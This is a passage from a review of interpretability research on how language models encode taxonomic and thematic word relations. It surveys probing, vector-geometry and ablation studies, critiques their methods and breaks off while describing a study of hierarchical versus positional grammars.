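*CAT, RAT, MEOW* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' internal vectors with people's choices. The researchers used 2,539 sets of three words from an existing dataset. For each set, at least 17 people had decided which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The researchers took the majority's choice as the human answer, and counted a layer as choosing the word whose vector had the higher cosine with the third word's vector.

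They tested 32 models with between 270 million and 9 billion parameters, and recorded the agreement at each model's best layer. Guessing would give 0.50, and individual people agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time. Models that had only learned to predict text scored between 0.59 and 0.82, and a model with just 450 million parameters scored highest. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.66 to 0.79, but made little difference to several others.

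This agreement doesn't show which relation the models had learned, because the question didn't define "closer in meaning". The disagreements between models and people may be more informative. Most people chose *meow* as closer to *cat*, while every model without instruction tuning chose *rat*. For *dryer*, people chose *lint* and the models chose *dishwasher*. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes judge by association where models more often judge by type.

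They offer this only as a possibility, since it rests on a few examples that they selected because people largely agreed with one another and all the models chose the other word. Examples selected this way cannot show how often models choose type over association. Some of the associations are also not strictly thematic, since a meow is a sound a cat makes, not a second thing in the same event. Spelling may have affected some choices too. On a similar list for instruction-tuned models, people and models disagreed about whether *train* was closer to *training* or *railroad*.

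Linhardt and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned models the question in words. For a model with 500 million parameters, its answers matched the human majority 44 per cent of the time, while its vectors had matched it 80 per cent of the time. A larger model from the same family reached 79 per cent on both measures. The researchers conclude that small models may contain more knowledge than their answers show.

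### Same kind against same scene

A more direct test is to compare the two relations by checking whether *cat* is closer to another animal or to *milk*. Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026), in *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling at BabyLM*, ran this test on small BERT models that they trained from scratch on 10 million or 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child hears. Their main question was whether models learn better from speech sounds and intonation than from spelling, so they trained each model on one of four kinds of input.

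The study used 68 words that children learn early, from six categories such as animals, food and vehicles. It averaged each word's vectors in the model's final layer over up to 30 excerpts of conversation. It then compared each target word with a word from its own category, a thematic partner from another category and an unrelated word. The table shows how often the word from the same category was closer to the target than the alternative was. Guessing would give 0.50.

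| Input | Thematic partner, 10 million words | Thematic partner, 100 million words | Unrelated word, 10 million words | Unrelated word, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | 0.537 | 0.570 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Speech sounds | 0.560 | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.737 |
| Sounds and phrase breaks | 0.490 | 0.540 | 0.600 | 0.703 |
| Sounds, breaks and intonation | 0.607 | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.747 |

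After training on 100 million words of ordinary text, the model placed a word closer to another of the same kind than to an unrelated word 86 per cent of the time. It placed a word closer to another of the same kind than to a thematic partner only 57 per cent of the time, so a word like "cat" was nearly as likely to be closer to "milk" as to the name of another animal. The vectors clearly reflected both relations, with a slight preference for kind.

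Even that slight preference is uncertain. Ku and Pierrehumbert give a standard error of about 0.028 for these scores, calculated as if all 300 comparisons were independent. But there were only about 30 target words, each used in about ten comparisons with the same thematic partner, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. They also trained each model only once, and some of their thematic pairs, such as *pocket* and *hand*, were more loosely connected.

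The same vectors still grouped words by category quite well. The researchers sorted all 68 words into six clusters and scored the match with the true categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model trained on 100 million words of ordinary text scored 0.576 with one sorting method and 0.717 with another. The model that had sounds and phrase breaks scored 0.637 with the first method, the highest score for that method, although it had shown the weakest tendency to place words closer to taxonomic partners than to thematic ones. A space can have clear categories and still place many words close to their thematic partners.

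These results are hard to compare with the suggestion that larger models favour type. The models differed greatly in size and training, and Linhardt and colleagues did not design their triplets to make the two relations compete. Running comparisons like the cat–milk one on the larger models would show whether the preference for type grows with training.

### Relations as directions and regions

A model's vectors could encode a relation through a shared direction as well as through closeness. For a part–whole relation, the vector from *car* to *wheel* would then be roughly parallel to the vector from *bird* to *wing*. Proietti and Lenci (2025) tested this in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* with two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They used the vectors that each model assigns to words before its first layer and those it uses after its last layer to choose the next word.

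For each pair, they subtracted the vector of the whole, $h_i$, from the vector of the part, $m_i$. The average of these differences gave a general direction $g$:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i)$$

They then calculated the product $g \cdot (m_i - h_i)$ for each pair, leaving that pair out of the average. A positive product means the pair's step points partly along the general direction. Between 69 and 73 per cent of the real pairs had positive products, while the products for random pairs averaged about zero. But only 10 to 14 per cent of the real pairs had a larger product than any random pair, so the general direction for "part of" was weak.

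The alignment was much stronger within a category. For parts of vehicles, the average product with the vehicle direction was 33, compared with −2 to −1 for the directions based on mammals, buildings and birds. For parts of the other categories, the averages were 32 to 44 with their own category's direction and −2 to 9 with the others. Proietti and Lenci conclude that the model represents "part of a vehicle" and "part of a bird" separately, with little common to all parts.

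The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the 51 vehicle pairs involved only seven vehicles. Many of the steps therefore started from the same word, which alone would make them point in similar directions. Still, if thematic relations work in the same way, the step from *dog* to *leash* might have little in common with the step from *ship* to *harbour*. Averaging over all thematic pairs to find a single thematic direction could then yield almost nothing, even if the model encoded every pair.

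A third option is that words with a given relation to *dog* occupy their own region of the space. Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe that gives a pair of words $w$ and $v$ a score for each relation $r$:

$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v$$

Here $e_w$ and $e_v$ are the two words' vectors, and $W_r$ is a matrix the probe learns for relation $r$. When $w$ is *dog*, the matrix sets a direction, and words with that relation to *dog* should lie far along it. The probe predicts the relation with the highest score.

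The researchers tested six relations between nouns, including synonyms, opposites, parts and wholes, and the link between a kind and a broader category. They used no test words that had appeared in the probe's training. They also subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, to remove success that came only from learning how common each relation was. The scores combine precision and recall. The subtraction lowers the highest possible score, so for Llama a perfect probe would score about 0.76 on broader and narrower categories, and between about 0.84 and 1 on the others.

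| Relation | Early word vectors (fastText) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Broader category | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Narrower category | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Whole | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Part | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Opposite | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| No relation | 0.36 | 0.46 |

Llama recognised unrelated pairs better than any of the real relations, and was no better than the older vectors on synonyms and opposites. Two other language models, ModernBERT and LLaDA, scored between 0.04 and 0.23 on the real relations. This simple kind of probe therefore did not find clearly separate regions for the relations, though a more flexible one might.

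Cao and colleagues interpret their results as partial support for the distinction between relatedness and similarity. They treat categories and parts as relatedness, and synonyms as similarity. But the link between a dog and an animal is taxonomic, as is the link between two synonyms, and none of the six relations is thematic. The low score for synonyms therefore does not show that models represent thematic relations better than taxonomic ones.

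### Layers and units

None of the four studies of model vectors measured whether one relation is easiest to read in early layers and the other in late layers, which would be a first hint of a division between components. Ku and Pierrehumbert used only the final layer, and Proietti and Lenci only the vectors at the two ends of the model. Cao and colleagues compared groups of layers but did not include a thematic relation.

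Linhardt and colleagues tested every layer but did not separate their triplets into taxonomic and thematic ones. Agreement with people generally rose until the later layers, although the pattern varied by model family. In a 1.1-billion-parameter OpenELM model, it rose almost steadily until the last third of the layers, whereas in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, it peaked twice. Either peak could reflect taxonomic relations, thematic relations or a mixture. Plotting separate curves for taxonomic triplets such as *dog, bear, saddle* and thematic triplets such as *dog, leash, saddle* could show which.

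Even two different peaks would be weak evidence for separate components. The residual stream carries information forward, so the layer where a relation is easiest to read may not be the layer that added it. Two relations that are both easy to read in one layer may also share all its units. In the following invented example, a layer has two units and could represent three words in either of two ways.

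| Word | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| bear | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| leash | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

In arrangement 1, the first unit encodes that dogs and bears are animals, and the second encodes that dogs and leashes belong to walks. Arrangement 2 is the same set of points rotated by 45 degrees. Rotation preserves angles, so the cosines are the same in both arrangements: 0.71 for *dog* and *bear*, 0.71 for *dog* and *leash*, and 0 for *bear* and *leash*. Clusters based on these cosines would also be identical. A probe could do equally well on both arrangements, because replacing $W_r$ with $Q W_r Q^{\top}$, where $Q$ is the rotation matrix, leaves every pair's score unchanged.

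Ablation affects the two arrangements very differently. The next table shows the strength of each link, measured as the product of the two words' vectors. Before ablation, this product is 1 for both links.

| Unit set to zero | Arrangement 1: dog–bear | Arrangement 1: dog–leash | Arrangement 2: dog–bear | Arrangement 2: dog–leash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

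In arrangement 1, each unit supports one relation, so removing each unit in turn produces a perfect double dissociation. In arrangement 2, the same test makes the second unit look like a shared hub and the first seem to do nothing, although removing directions instead of units would still separate the relations. Cosines, clusters and probe scores are the same for both arrangements, so they cannot show which one a model has.

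## Evidence from locating and ablating semantic relations

No published study appears to have located taxonomic and thematic knowledge in a language model, ablated the components for each and tested the model on both. The closest experiments deal with a word's synonyms, opposites and categories, or with facts such as a country's capital. They improve on cosine similarities and probes alone because the researchers changed a model's activations and recorded the result.

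### Synonyms, opposites and categories

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) used 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonymy (happy–joyful), antonymy (happy–sad), hypernymy, where the second word is more general (dog–animal), and hyponymy, where it is more specific (dog–beagle). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs, such as dog–table, and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B". They ran the sentences through Pythia (70 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

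At each layer, a probe was trained to identify the relation from the average activation across the sentence. The training and test pairs had no words in common, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer. Guessing would give about 0.20.

| Relation | Pythia | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Opposite | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
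| More general word | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| More specific word | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Diera and Scherp report that the signals peak in the middle layers, but their evidence for a particular place is thin. They summarised the location of each relation by its centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by the probe's accuracy $a_l$ at each layer $l$:

$$\text{CoM} = \frac{\sum_l l\,a_l}{\sum_l a_l}$$

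This measure fell near the middle of the model for every relation, as it would for any relation that a probe could read equally well at every layer. Accuracy was fairly flat across layers, with the best layer only 2 to 9 points above the average one. The best layer also varied between relations and models, in no consistent order. It is safer to conclude that a probe can read these relations across much of the model.

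The researchers then tested whether a small number of sparse features carry each relation. They ranked a layer's 32,768 features by the weight a probe gave them and selected the top 256 in Llama, about 0.8 per cent. They set these features to zero in sentences that contained the relation and, in a separate test, injected them into sentences about unrelated words. The table shows the results for Llama at the layers with the largest effects. The last column gives the fall in the probe's preference for the right relation over its closest rival, in standardised units.

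| Relation | Net share of answers that switched to it after injection | Share of answers that left it after ablation | Fall in preference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 66% | 24% | 0.35 |
| Opposite | 79% | 62% | 0.49 |
| More general word | 69% | 35% | 0.18 |
| More specific word | 75% | 41% | 0.94 |

Ablating an equal number of random features had less than a tenth of the effect. Rewording the sentences as "A occurs with B", or giving only the two words, did not weaken the ablation. With these prompts, it changed more than half of the answers on average. The effects were weak or unstable in the smaller models.

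Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, so that it survives the loss of some features, whereas hyponymy depends on a compact set. Ablation reduced preference about five times as much for hyponymy as for hypernymy, which supports this conclusion. The probe's answers support it less well, because ablation changed 41 per cent of them for hyponymy and 35 per cent for hypernymy. The two relations are also the same link read in opposite directions. Anyone who knows that a beagle is a kind of dog knows both, so a difference between them is hardly evidence of two separate bodies of knowledge.

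A more serious limit is that the experiment measured the effect of ablation on a probe, not on the model's own answers. The researchers ablated the features on which the probe relied. Removing the most heavily weighted inputs of a simple classifier will usually change its output, even if the rest of the model never uses those inputs. The comparison with random features doesn't solve this problem, because the probe gives most of them little weight. Diera and Scherp accordingly make no claim about the model's predictions. They also report the effect of each ablation only on the relation it targeted, so we don't know whether removing the features for hyponymy would harm synonymy or a thematic relation, such as the link between a dog and a leash.

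Two studies that traced categories through whole models also found little sharp localisation. In *Beyond Individual Facts*, Burger, Hu and Le (2024) studied taxonomic and part–whole categories in GPT models. They found that related categories depended on similar areas of a model, but they could not tie smaller subsets of a category to specific regions.

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, used activation patching to compare specific concepts with general ones in six models. For example, they took a model's activations for *bagel* from a sentence that defined a bagel and copied them over the activations for *cherry* in "The color of a cherry is". If *brown* became more likely, the copied layer presumably held information about bagels. More specific concepts appeared in earlier layers than more general ones in 61 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per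 cent for a random order. Results for single attention heads varied so much that the researchers think the models spread concepts across heads. The patch carried information about bagels, such as their colour, so the experiment concerns where a model holds specific and general concepts. It does not show where the model holds the link between them.

### Membership and resemblance

A model might store the two sides of a taxonomic relation separately, with category membership (which animals are birds) in one place and similarity (what resembles a bird) in another. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested this with an invented property in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They told a model that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable too. A model that uses only category membership should answer yes for every bird and no for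 everything else.

The study tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 2,016 true pairs of a category and a member, such as bird–eagle, and as many false ones. Half of the false pairs were similar (bird–bee) and half were not (bird–cabinet). The models answered correctly 79 to 90 per cent of the time. They were also more likely to say yes when the two things were similar, whether or not one belonged to the other's category.

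The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the models make this judgement. The method learns a rotation of the activations at one layer and one word, so that a block of the rotated coordinates carries the judgement "B is a kind of A". The researchers then copied that block from a run on a true pair, such as bird–robin, into a run on a false pair, such as bird–orchid. If the block carries the judgement, the answer should switch from no to yes. The method worked best at the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B.

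They trained the rotation on a balanced mixture of pairs, then tested it on pairs in which membership and resemblance conflict, such as an atypical bird or an insect that resembles a bird. They measured similarity both by the contexts in which words appear in text and by people's judgements of which of three things is the odd one out. The table shows how often the copied block had the expected effect.

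| Model | Text-based similarity: balanced pairs | Text-based similarity: conflicting pairs | People's judgements: balanced pairs | People's judgements: conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

As a control, the researchers replaced *yes* and *no* with the arbitrary words *chart* and *view*. The method did worse with these words, so it had not simply learned to force any desired answer.

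Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle taxonomy with similarity. The drop on conflicting pairs fits this, although part of the drop may come from elsewhere in the network. The undamaged models also leaned towards answering yes for similar non-members, and Llama 3 favoured this wrong answer on average when similarity was defined by people's judgements. The copied block is unlikely to separate taxonomy from similarity better than the behaviour it helps produce.

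This entanglement is entirely within taxonomic knowledge, because resemblance is part of what makes a dog and a bear taxonomically related. Rodriguez and colleagues give dog–bone as an example of a thematic relation but did not test such pairs as a group. Their false pairs may still offer some evidence. The text-based measure gave *vehicle* and *headlight* a similarity of 0.82, though a headlight is a part of a vehicle, not a kind of vehicle. Conflicts chosen by this measure reduced the success rate by only 3 to 5 points, compared with 17 or 18 points for conflicts based on people's judgements. Perhaps resemblance interferes easily with the directions that represent membership, and association interferes less. Sorting the existing false pairs by whether the two things are thematically related or resemble each other would be an easy way to test this.

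### Neurons for factual relations

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, came closer to the missing test because they measured the model's own answers and checked how each ablation affected other relations. They studied 12 factual relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Half covered facts about people, such as a person's mother, occupation or instrument, and the rest concerned companies, products, landmarks and stars.

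To find the neurons for a company's chief executive, for example, they collected questions such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?" that the model answered correctly, and four times as many questions about other relations. They scored each neuron by how well its output alone separated the two groups and selected the 3,000 with the best scores. They set the outputs of these neurons to zero and asked 50 new questions about other companies. They counted every output of the MLPs' three weight matrices as a neuron. This gives 835,584 neurons in the smaller model, so they removed about 0.36 per cent.

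Accuracy on the new questions fell for most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons instead made little difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the relation itself because the new questions involved different people and companies. But the old and new questions shared their wording. A neuron that merely responds to the word *CEO* would score highly, and removing it might lower accuracy on any question containing that word. Removing neurons found with English questions also reduced accuracy on most relations in five other languages, which is some evidence against such a narrow explanation.

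Larger ablations were less selective. In the smaller model, removing 50 neurons cut accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80 to 50 per cent. Average accuracy on other relations stayed steady until the researchers had removed between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons. When they removed the top 50,000 neurons for company headquarters, accuracy on every relation fell almost to zero, which suggests general damage to the model.

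The averages hide uneven effects. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport harmed answers about the athlete's playing position, but removing the neurons for position did not harm answers about the sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can infer the position. If so, this one-way effect comes from the order of the steps and doesn't require two separate stores. Some ablations improved performance. In the smaller model, accuracy on people's mothers rose after removing the neurons for five of the other eleven relations. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the smaller model but harmed them in the larger one. Both models had learned from the same data, so a pattern of selective damage in one model may not hold even in a closely related one.

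The overlap between sets of neurons varied widely. The sets for fathers and mothers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though the questions also involved many of the same celebrities. The sets for occupation and playing position shared 297. Two random sets of this size would share about 11, but the overlap expected by chance is higher here because most of the chosen neurons were in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues found that heavy overlap between two relations' neurons did not reliably predict how much ablating one relation's neurons would harm the other relation.

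Each set also contained a good deal of redundancy. The smaller model still answered 103 of the test questions correctly after the researchers removed the top 1,000 neurons for the relevant relation, but it failed on them after they removed the top 3,000. When they removed only the additional 2,000, it failed on just 25 of the 103. On the other 78, the model failed only when it lost both groups of neurons.

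Liu and colleagues applied the same method to concepts, such as companies and superheroes, by looking for neurons that respond to one kind of thing regardless of the question. Most of the neurons they found were tied to a concept or a relation, but not both. The main exceptions linked a concept to a related relation, such as neurons that responded both to companies and to questions about chief executives. Removing 3,000 concept neurons greatly reduced accuracy on facts about stars and superheroes but had little effect on facts about people in the larger model.

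Concept neurons may be the closest thing in this study to taxonomic knowledge, since they mark things of the same kind. But the researchers tested them with questions such as which constellation a star belongs to. They did not test whether the damaged model could still identify which things are stars or what a star resembles.

The 12 relations do not fit well into the taxonomic and thematic categories. Kacmajor and colleagues treat thematic relations as only one part of the non-taxonomic ones, so many relations are neither taxonomic nor thematic. For example, a company and the city of its headquarters are different kinds of thing, and they do not play complementary parts in an event. The relation between musicians and their instruments is probably the closest to a thematic one, because they play complementary parts in a performance. A person's occupation is the closest to a taxonomic relation,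 because it assigns the person to a kind.

In the smaller model, removing 50 neurons harmed answers about instruments about as much as answers about constellations, whereas removing 50,000 still left accuracy on occupations at about 20 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relation with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer neurons. This is a simpler explanation than thematic knowledge being compact and taxonomic knowledge being widespread. A test comparing dog–bear with dog–leash would have to balance the number of possible answers to rule out this simpler explanation.

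### What a question is about and what it asks

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the subject of a question from the relation it asks about in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the five most active sparse features at each word and layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their activity across the words was above 0.9. They then discarded features that are active in too many contexts and treated the small connected groups that remained as components.

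Ablating these groups had different effects. The intact model gave *Beijing* a probability of 97 per cent as the capital of China. Removing the component for China took away the subject but spared the relation. The most likely answers were now capitals of other countries, with *Madrid* first at 39 per cent, followed by *Warsaw* and *Rome*. Removing the component for capitals did roughly the reverse. The most likely words were then *the*, *China* and *Beijing*, none above 12 per cent.

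The researchers also replaced one component with another by ablating the original and amplifying the new one. When they asked for the language of China and replaced the China component with the Nigeria component, the model answered "English". The table shows how often such replacements produced the intended answer on three tasks. The verb task asked for a verb's synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter.

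| Task | New subject | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Replacing whole components worked better than replacing single features. For countries, replacing only the most influential feature succeeded 83 per cent of the time when changing the subject and 75 per cent when changing both the subject and the relation. This suggests that the model represents a concept across a group of features, even when researchers can isolate that group.

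These figures partly reflect how the researchers chose the components. They selected some by hand because ablating them changed the output in the expected way, and for verbs they used whichever components gave the best results. But they also tested the components on reworded questions, which makes it less likely that the successes depended on particular sentences.

Attempts to switch a question to synonyms or antonyms, the relations that matter most here, succeeded 0 per cent of the time, as did attempts to switch to the past tense. Deng and colleagues point out that a verb has many acceptable synonyms, so the model may lack a group of features like the one it has for capital cities, which promotes a small set of answers. They suggest that attention heads may handle such relations. The same difficulty could arise for *dog*, which has many taxonomic relatives and many thematic partners.

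Removing the verb components also caused wider damage. The next table shows the model's accuracy after ablation. Tests within a task excluded questions with the same combination of subject and relation as the ablated one, so ablating perfectly specific components would leave every score at 100.

| Components removed | Facts about countries | Translation of words | Changes to verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
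| For countries and their facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| For words and target languages | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| For verbs and their changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The components for countries and translation were fairly specific, but removing those for verbs harmed all three tasks about equally. A component that contributes to synonyms in this sense may only help the model answer questions in general.

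The location of the components raises a further problem for future tests. Most country components began in the first layer, while those for capitals, currencies and languages were concentrated in the last quarter to half of the model. If a model processes *dog* as a subject and "is the same kind of thing as" and "goes with" as relations, it might have one early component for *dog* and a later one for each relation. Ablating each later component would then produce a double dissociation, even if all the model's knowledge about dogs were stored in one place. To distinguish separate stores from separate ways of using one store, researchers would need to vary the prompts, for example by comparing direct questions with ordinary sentences in which only one kind of knowledge helps predict the next word.

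Deng and colleagues also tried a taxonomic task, on the class, order and family of 26 animals, but left it out of their main results because Gemma 2 2B got too many questions wrong. Still, an animal's component for class was usually part of its component for order, which was usually part of its component for family. Grouping the animals by the overlap between their family components recovered their classes accurately but made notable mistakes with orders and families. These results are consistent with the model using nested sets of features for broad and narrow categories. But because the model could not do the task reliably, ablation could not show whether it needed those features.

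### The missing comparison

Set against the four measurements that a test of the dispute needs, the existing work leaves most of the table empty.

| Components removed | Effect on taxonomic knowledge | Effect on thematic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Located with taxonomic pairs | Diera and Scherp measured the effect on a probe, not on the model's answers | No measurement |
| Located with thematic pairs | No measurement | No measurement |

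The missing results include both tests of one relation after ablating the other, and these are the results that could distinguish separate components from a shared hub.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports ablations of neurons that respond to agents and locations, but these are thematic roles, not thematic relations, so the results do not provide the evidence needed here. They are also hard to interpret. The models scored only 2 to 8 per cent before the ablation, which left little room for scores to fall, and in the largest model removing the agent neurons raised the score from 5.4 to 11.2 per cent in a single run.

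Picture naming would be an imperfect substitute. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* reports that different damage settings were associated with different types of error. But if a damaged model called a dog "leash", the error would be as hard to interpret as the same error in a patient.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* describes a more promising design for studying attention heads. It finds a set of heads for one subtype of relation, then tests that set on the same subtype, on other subtypes in the same family and on other families. It also separates the heads that rank highly for every family from those that remain important for one family once the general heads are removed. The general heads would be candidates for a hub, and the rest for specialised components. The benchmark's association family is too broad to represent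 thematic relations, so researchers would have to add a family of pairs such as dog–leash and ship–harbour.

Researchers would also have to match the word pairs for how often the two words occur together. Liu and colleagues counted the documents in a large public text collection that mention both the subject and the answer of each fact. Facts that survived ablation generally had higher counts, but the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

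## Evidence from ablating broader abilities

Researchers have ablated the components behind grammar, arithmetic and social reasoning much more thoroughly than those behind relations between words. Their results suggest what to expect from the missing experiment on taxonomic and thematic relations. If models used the same components for grammar and arithmetic, it would be surprising to find separate components for taxonomic pairs like dog–bear and thematic pairs like dog–leash.

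### Language and reasoning

AlKhamissi and colleagues used their localiser, which compares sentences with strings of non-words, on 18 models and found language-selective units in all of them. They then ran ablations on 10 models. After they removed the top 1 per cent of these units, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word *fool*. It still finished the sentence correctly when they removed the same number of random units instead. Removing only 0.125 per cent of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

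The team tried the same approach on two other abilities that have their own networks in the brain. They looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social reasoning by comparing stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the top 1 per cent of units had the expected effect on difficult mathematics problems in three of ten models, and on questions about false beliefs in four.

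The tests may have been too weak to find these units in the other models. The social localiser had only ten stories of each kind, and each ability had only one benchmark. Even with better tests, a model without its language units could not process a question, so it would fail at mathematics whether or not its mathematical components were intact. In contrast, people with severe aphasia can often still do arithmetic, because researchers can present sums without words.

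*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer separation in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers used attribution scores to choose the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons that mattered most. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the other problem in the pair, and measured the effect on the remaining 45 tasks.

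| Neurons removed | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average | 25.9% | 2.5% |

These averages fit the pattern of a double dissociation, and Han and colleagues obtained similar results with mean and zero ablation. The average Jaccard overlap between two tasks' neurons was 12.9 per cent within a domain and 3.0 per cent across domains. Most of the neurons for all four domains were in the same middle-to-late layers, although some language neurons were in early ones. Removing whole layers would therefore have hidden most of the separation.

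Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could explain some of the overlap. Physical problems mention objects and materials, for example, and social problems mention people and feelings. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents many of these words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. This check is not conclusive, because GPT-2 probably represents the words more crudely than the larger models do. However, Han and colleagues also report that similarity between prompts did not account for all the overlap.

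The two studies' results on language seem to conflict. Removing language units left AlKhamissi and colleagues' models unable to do any task in words, whereas removing language neurons barely affected reasoning in Han and colleagues' models. This is probably because the studies located different components. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which finds whatever a model needs to read, while Han and colleagues compared phrases like "the key is" and "the keys are", which finds only what it needs to choose the right verb. AlKhamissi and colleagues also removed up to ten times as large a share, and took it from the output of whole layers. The choice of control could matter just as much for word relations. Comparing dog–bear with non-words would mostly find components for reading, and ablating those would make taxonomic and thematic knowledge look inseparable.

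### Kinds of grammatical rule

Grammar allows finer comparisons within a single domain. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they compared the activity of units across 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences and selected the 1 per cent whose activity differed most.

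The selection was reliable. When the researchers located units separately with each half of the sentences for a phenomenon, the two sets shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Ablating the units lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the average drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model, and the phenomena with the most consistent units did not show reliably larger drops. Units can therefore respond very consistently to a phenomenon without being necessary for the model to handle it.

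Linguists group the 67 phenomena into 12 categories. For six of these categories, the table shows the average number of units that two phenomena shared. The example sentences are illustrations.

| Category | Correct and incorrect example | Shared with the same category | Shared with other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | these dogs / these dog | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject–verb agreement | the dogs bark / the dogs barks | 40.3% | 9.5% |
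| Anaphor agreement | the girl hurt herself / the girl hurt himself | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Argument structure | the dog slept / the dog slept the bed | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Irregular forms | the dog ate / the dog eaten | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Quantifiers | there was a dog / there was each dog | 2.1% | 3.0% |

The three kinds of agreement also shared units with one another, and this pattern held in Russian and Chinese. But phenomena involving quantifiers shared no more units with each other than with the rest of grammar. Linguists have good reasons to group these phenomena together, but the models do not seem to handle them with one set of units.

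The same could be true of taxonomic relations. Dog–bear and hammer–saw are both taxonomic pairs, but a model might use different units for animals and tools, much as Llama 2 represented the parts of vehicles and the parts of birds in different directions. Before comparing taxonomic with thematic relations, researchers should check that units found using pairs of animals also matter for pairs of tools, and that units found using thematic pairs like dog–leash also matter for others like ship–harbour.

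This study ablated each set of units and tested the effect only on that set's own phenomenon. The low overlap between sets suggests but doesn't prove that removing the units for subject–verb agreement would leave a model's handling of quantifiers intact.

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, tested each set of components on both kinds of material. They compared rules that depend on how words form phrases, as in human languages, with artificial rules that depend only on word position. One positional rule puts *doesn't* in fifth place, which gives "a woman reads a doesn't chapter". The researchers wrote nine grammars of each kind, in English, Italian and Japanese. They showed each of six models ten labelled sentences from a grammar and asked whether a new sentence followed the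 same rule.

They used attribution scores to find the top 1 per cent of components for each grammar, counting each number in the output of an attention module or MLP as a component. They then pooled the components for all the phrase-based grammars into one set and those for the positional grammars into another. The positional set was about twice as large because the positional grammars had little in common, so the researchers cut it down to match the phrase-based set layer by layer. They also added a random set of the same size.

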